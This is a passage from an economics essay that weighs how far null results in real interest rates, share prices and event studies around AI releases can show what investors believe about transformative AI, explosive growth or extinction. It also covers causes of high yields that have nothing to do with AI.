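A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a belief when investors hold it. Tests based on bond yields, share prices and reactions to AI news are sensitive to different beliefs.

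| Null result | What it could exclude, if the theory holds | What it could not exclude | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-term real rates | Investors are nearly certain of explosive growth or extinction within a decade | A moderate probability, a late date, mild acceleration or offsetting effects | High for near-certainty, low for a 10–20% chance |
| Share prices that imply only a boom | Investors are nearly certain of extinction within a decade | Explosive growth, or a moderate chance of extinction | Close to zero for explosive growth under log utility |
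| No reaction to AI news | Each release changes investors' beliefs a lot | A high probability that investors already held, or small changes that add up | Low for a single release, moderate for an average over 30 |

### Ordinary long-term real rates

The inversion formula implies that a 90% chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years would add at least 7.7 percentage points to a 30-year yield, even if the risk then disappeared. No baseline in serious use is low enough to reconcile an increase of that size with a yield of 3.19%. If the consumption-smoothing theory holds, bond investors are not nearly certain that explosive growth or extinction will come by 2036.

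Weaker beliefs are much harder to detect. The second column below shows the effects that Chow and colleagues calculated. The other two columns are based on the assumptions that the yield without AI is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one or two percentage points, and that a reader claims a signal only if a yield that high would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

| Belief in early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Chance of detection, one-point uncertainty | Chance of detection, two-point uncertainty |
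|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 13% | 8% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 29% | 14% |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points | 91% | 44% |
| 50% by 2032, same annual chance afterwards | 6.5 points | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 50% by 2027, same annual chance afterwards | 13 points | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Uncertainty of one or two percentage points is realistic. The model that Chow and colleagues used gives a real interest rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That error of 1.2 points is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The rate also rose two points during 2022, a rise they attributed mainly to causes other than AI.

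Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were not expecting the Cotra timeline (45% by 2043) or anything shorter. The table supports this conclusion fairly well if the baseline is uncertain by one point, but not if it is uncertain by two. Fear of a weak economy makes detection even harder. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance of permanent stagnation by 2053, the effect of the Cotra timeline fell from 3 points to 2.1. With one point of baseline uncertainty, this lowers the chance of detection from 91% to 68%.

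Bond prices may not reflect transformative AI that investors expect only after the bonds mature. An investor who is certain that it will arrive in 2060 has no reason to pay less for a bond that matures in 2056. Mild acceleration in growth is also hard to detect. In his Mercatus Center interview, Basil Halperin said that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to infer from interest rates, and that the rates rule out only the extreme scenario over a short horizon.

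Even a strong belief in rapid growth might not show up in long-term yields if other effects offset it, for example if bond buyers expect to miss the gains. For this reason, Maresca advises caution in using these yields as a signal in the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution.

### Share prices that imply only a boom

Anthropic's share price is consistent with an AI boom in an economy that grows at an ordinary pace. This is evidence against explosive growth only if explosive growth would have changed the price, and under log utility it would not. With the lower risk aversion that Chow and colleagues' regressions suggest, explosive growth would raise the price. A reader could then detect investors' confident belief in explosive growth, but only if the reader also knew how much of the economy investors expected the company to capture.

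Share prices provide better evidence about imminent extinction. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 traded at 94 times their annual dividends. If every investor were certain that humanity would die out in ten years, the shares would be worth roughly ten years of dividends, or about a tenth of that price. Hope of large profits can fairly easily offset the effect of a 20% chance of extinction on share prices, but to offset a 90% chance, the shares would have to be worth ten times as much in the futures where people survive.

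This is useful because real rates are nearly the same under the two outcomes. In the model by Chow and colleagues, increasing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### No reaction to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields reacted around AI releases, so their main result is not a null. Their null results are for share prices, the value of the dollar, and Treasury yields around the "slower" releases.

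These nulls have a special weakness, because prices should respond only to surprises. A trader who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2035 has no reason to trade on the latest model's release if the model was exactly as good as expected, and a trader who has never considered the subject won't trade on it either.

An event study can also miss small reactions that add up to a large change. If an average over 30 releases has a standard error of about 0.055 points, a true effect of 0.11 points has only about an even chance of being statistically significant. But 30 rises of that size would increase the yield by 3.3 points. For investors who started with no belief in transformative AI, that would take the implied chance of arrival within 30 years from zero to 63%. An event study and a test of the yield's level therefore exclude more together than either does alone.

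Checking several prices can keep a null result in one from being mistaken for investors' indifference in every market. Around the releases that suggested slower progress, Treasury yields hardly changed, but the extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries rose significantly.

Economists also use the absence of a market reaction as evidence about what drives yields. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, AI shares fell because investors worried about regulation and stricter permits for data centres. The economist Robin Brooks (2026) called this a "natural experiment" in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. Two-year and ten-year Treasury yields fell that week, but the forward yield for the ten years starting in 2036 did not. Brooks concluded that budget deficits, not AI, had pushed up long-term yields.

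Brooks's test is a reasonable check on the claim that AI companies' borrowing drives long-term yields, though it covers only one week. In that same week, a report showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000, which tends to push yields up. The test is much less informative about transformative AI. If investors see a 2% chance each year that it arrives, and stricter permits delay the start of that risk by two years, the annual chance between 2036 and 2046 is still 2%, so the forward yield he examined should not move.

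### Why several nulls can count as one

The likelihood ratios of the three nulls can't simply be multiplied, because the nulls aren't independent evidence. If traders have never modelled transformative AI, all three will appear whether it is near or not. When the same traders set all the prices, the combined likelihood ratio can't fall below 1 − a, however many nulls there are.

With a prior of 40%, the probability therefore can't fall below about 35% if a = 0.2, or about 6% if a = 0.9. Better evidence of what traders have modelled would do more to lower the 35% figure than finding another market that didn't react.

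### High prices with another cause

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high real rate or an expensive AI share that investors expect transformative AI. The ten-year real yield rose 0.76 percentage points between 27 February 2026 and early September, which was 92% of the rise in the ordinary ten-year yield, according to Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026). Under the inversion formula, that rise would mean investors had added about a 7% chance of transformative AI within ten years.

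Mint gives several explanations for higher yields that don't involve such a belief. The US government was refunding tariff revenue, which worsened its deficit. Private investors, who are more sensitive to price than central banks, owned about 75% of Treasuries, up from roughly 50% a decade earlier. Companies had also issued nearly $1.7 trillion of bonds in eight months, 27% more than a year before, partly to pay for AI. An investor can demand a higher yield for these reasons and still expect growth to stay at 2% forever.

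Commentators disagree about how much of the rise in long-term yields comes from AI. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argued from data on US saving and investment that the budget deficit was overwhelmingly responsible. ING, as cited by Financial Express, estimates that AI-related borrowing accounts for about 5% of the rise and hopes that AI will raise growth for about 14%, which means that about 86% of the rise does not reflect those hopes.

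Monetary policy can also produce false signals. In late November, investors put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise in December at about 95%, and *US-Anleihen* notes that high policy rates support real yields. Even so, the 30-year real yield had fallen from about 3.5% in early October to 3.19%. If the baseline yield is 3%, this fall would cut the implied chance of transformative AI within 30 years from 14% to under 6%. Investors' views about the next three decades are unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks.

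Comparing countries might help, because explosive growth or extinction would affect savers everywhere. French, British and Japanese borrowing costs also reached their highest levels in decades on 1 October, according to Hindustan Times' *US 10-year Treasury yield hits 5.34%, highest since 2002* (2026). But expensive oil and heavy government borrowing were international too. A fund manager quoted by Robertson thought spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI did. Rising real yields in countries with small deficits and little AI investment would be more persuasive.

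An ordinary technology boom can raise yields and share prices together, so agreement between bonds and shares is not a safe test either. In January 2000, near the height of the dotcom boom, the ten-year real yield reached a record 4.41%, and shares were about as expensive relative to dividends as in May 2026. With a 2% baseline, the formula would have implied a 21% chance of transformative AI by 2010, but investors were excited about the internet.

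The Bayesian example changes when rates are high. Let *f* be the chance that something other than AI pushes the real rate above 5%, and suppose this can also happen when transformative AI is near but traders have ignored it. The chance of a high rate is then (1 − a)f + 0.7a if transformative AI is near, and *f* if it is not. From the same prior of 40%, a high rate gives these probabilities:

| Chance of a high rate from other causes (*f*) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.9 |
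|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 89% |
| 25% | 48% | 64% |

Raising *f* from 5% to 25% barely changes the conclusion when the rate is ordinary, but it lowers the probability by about 25 percentage points when the rate is high. Someone who sees a real rate of 6% should therefore examine deficits, central bank policy and corporate borrowing before treating the rate as a forecast about AI.
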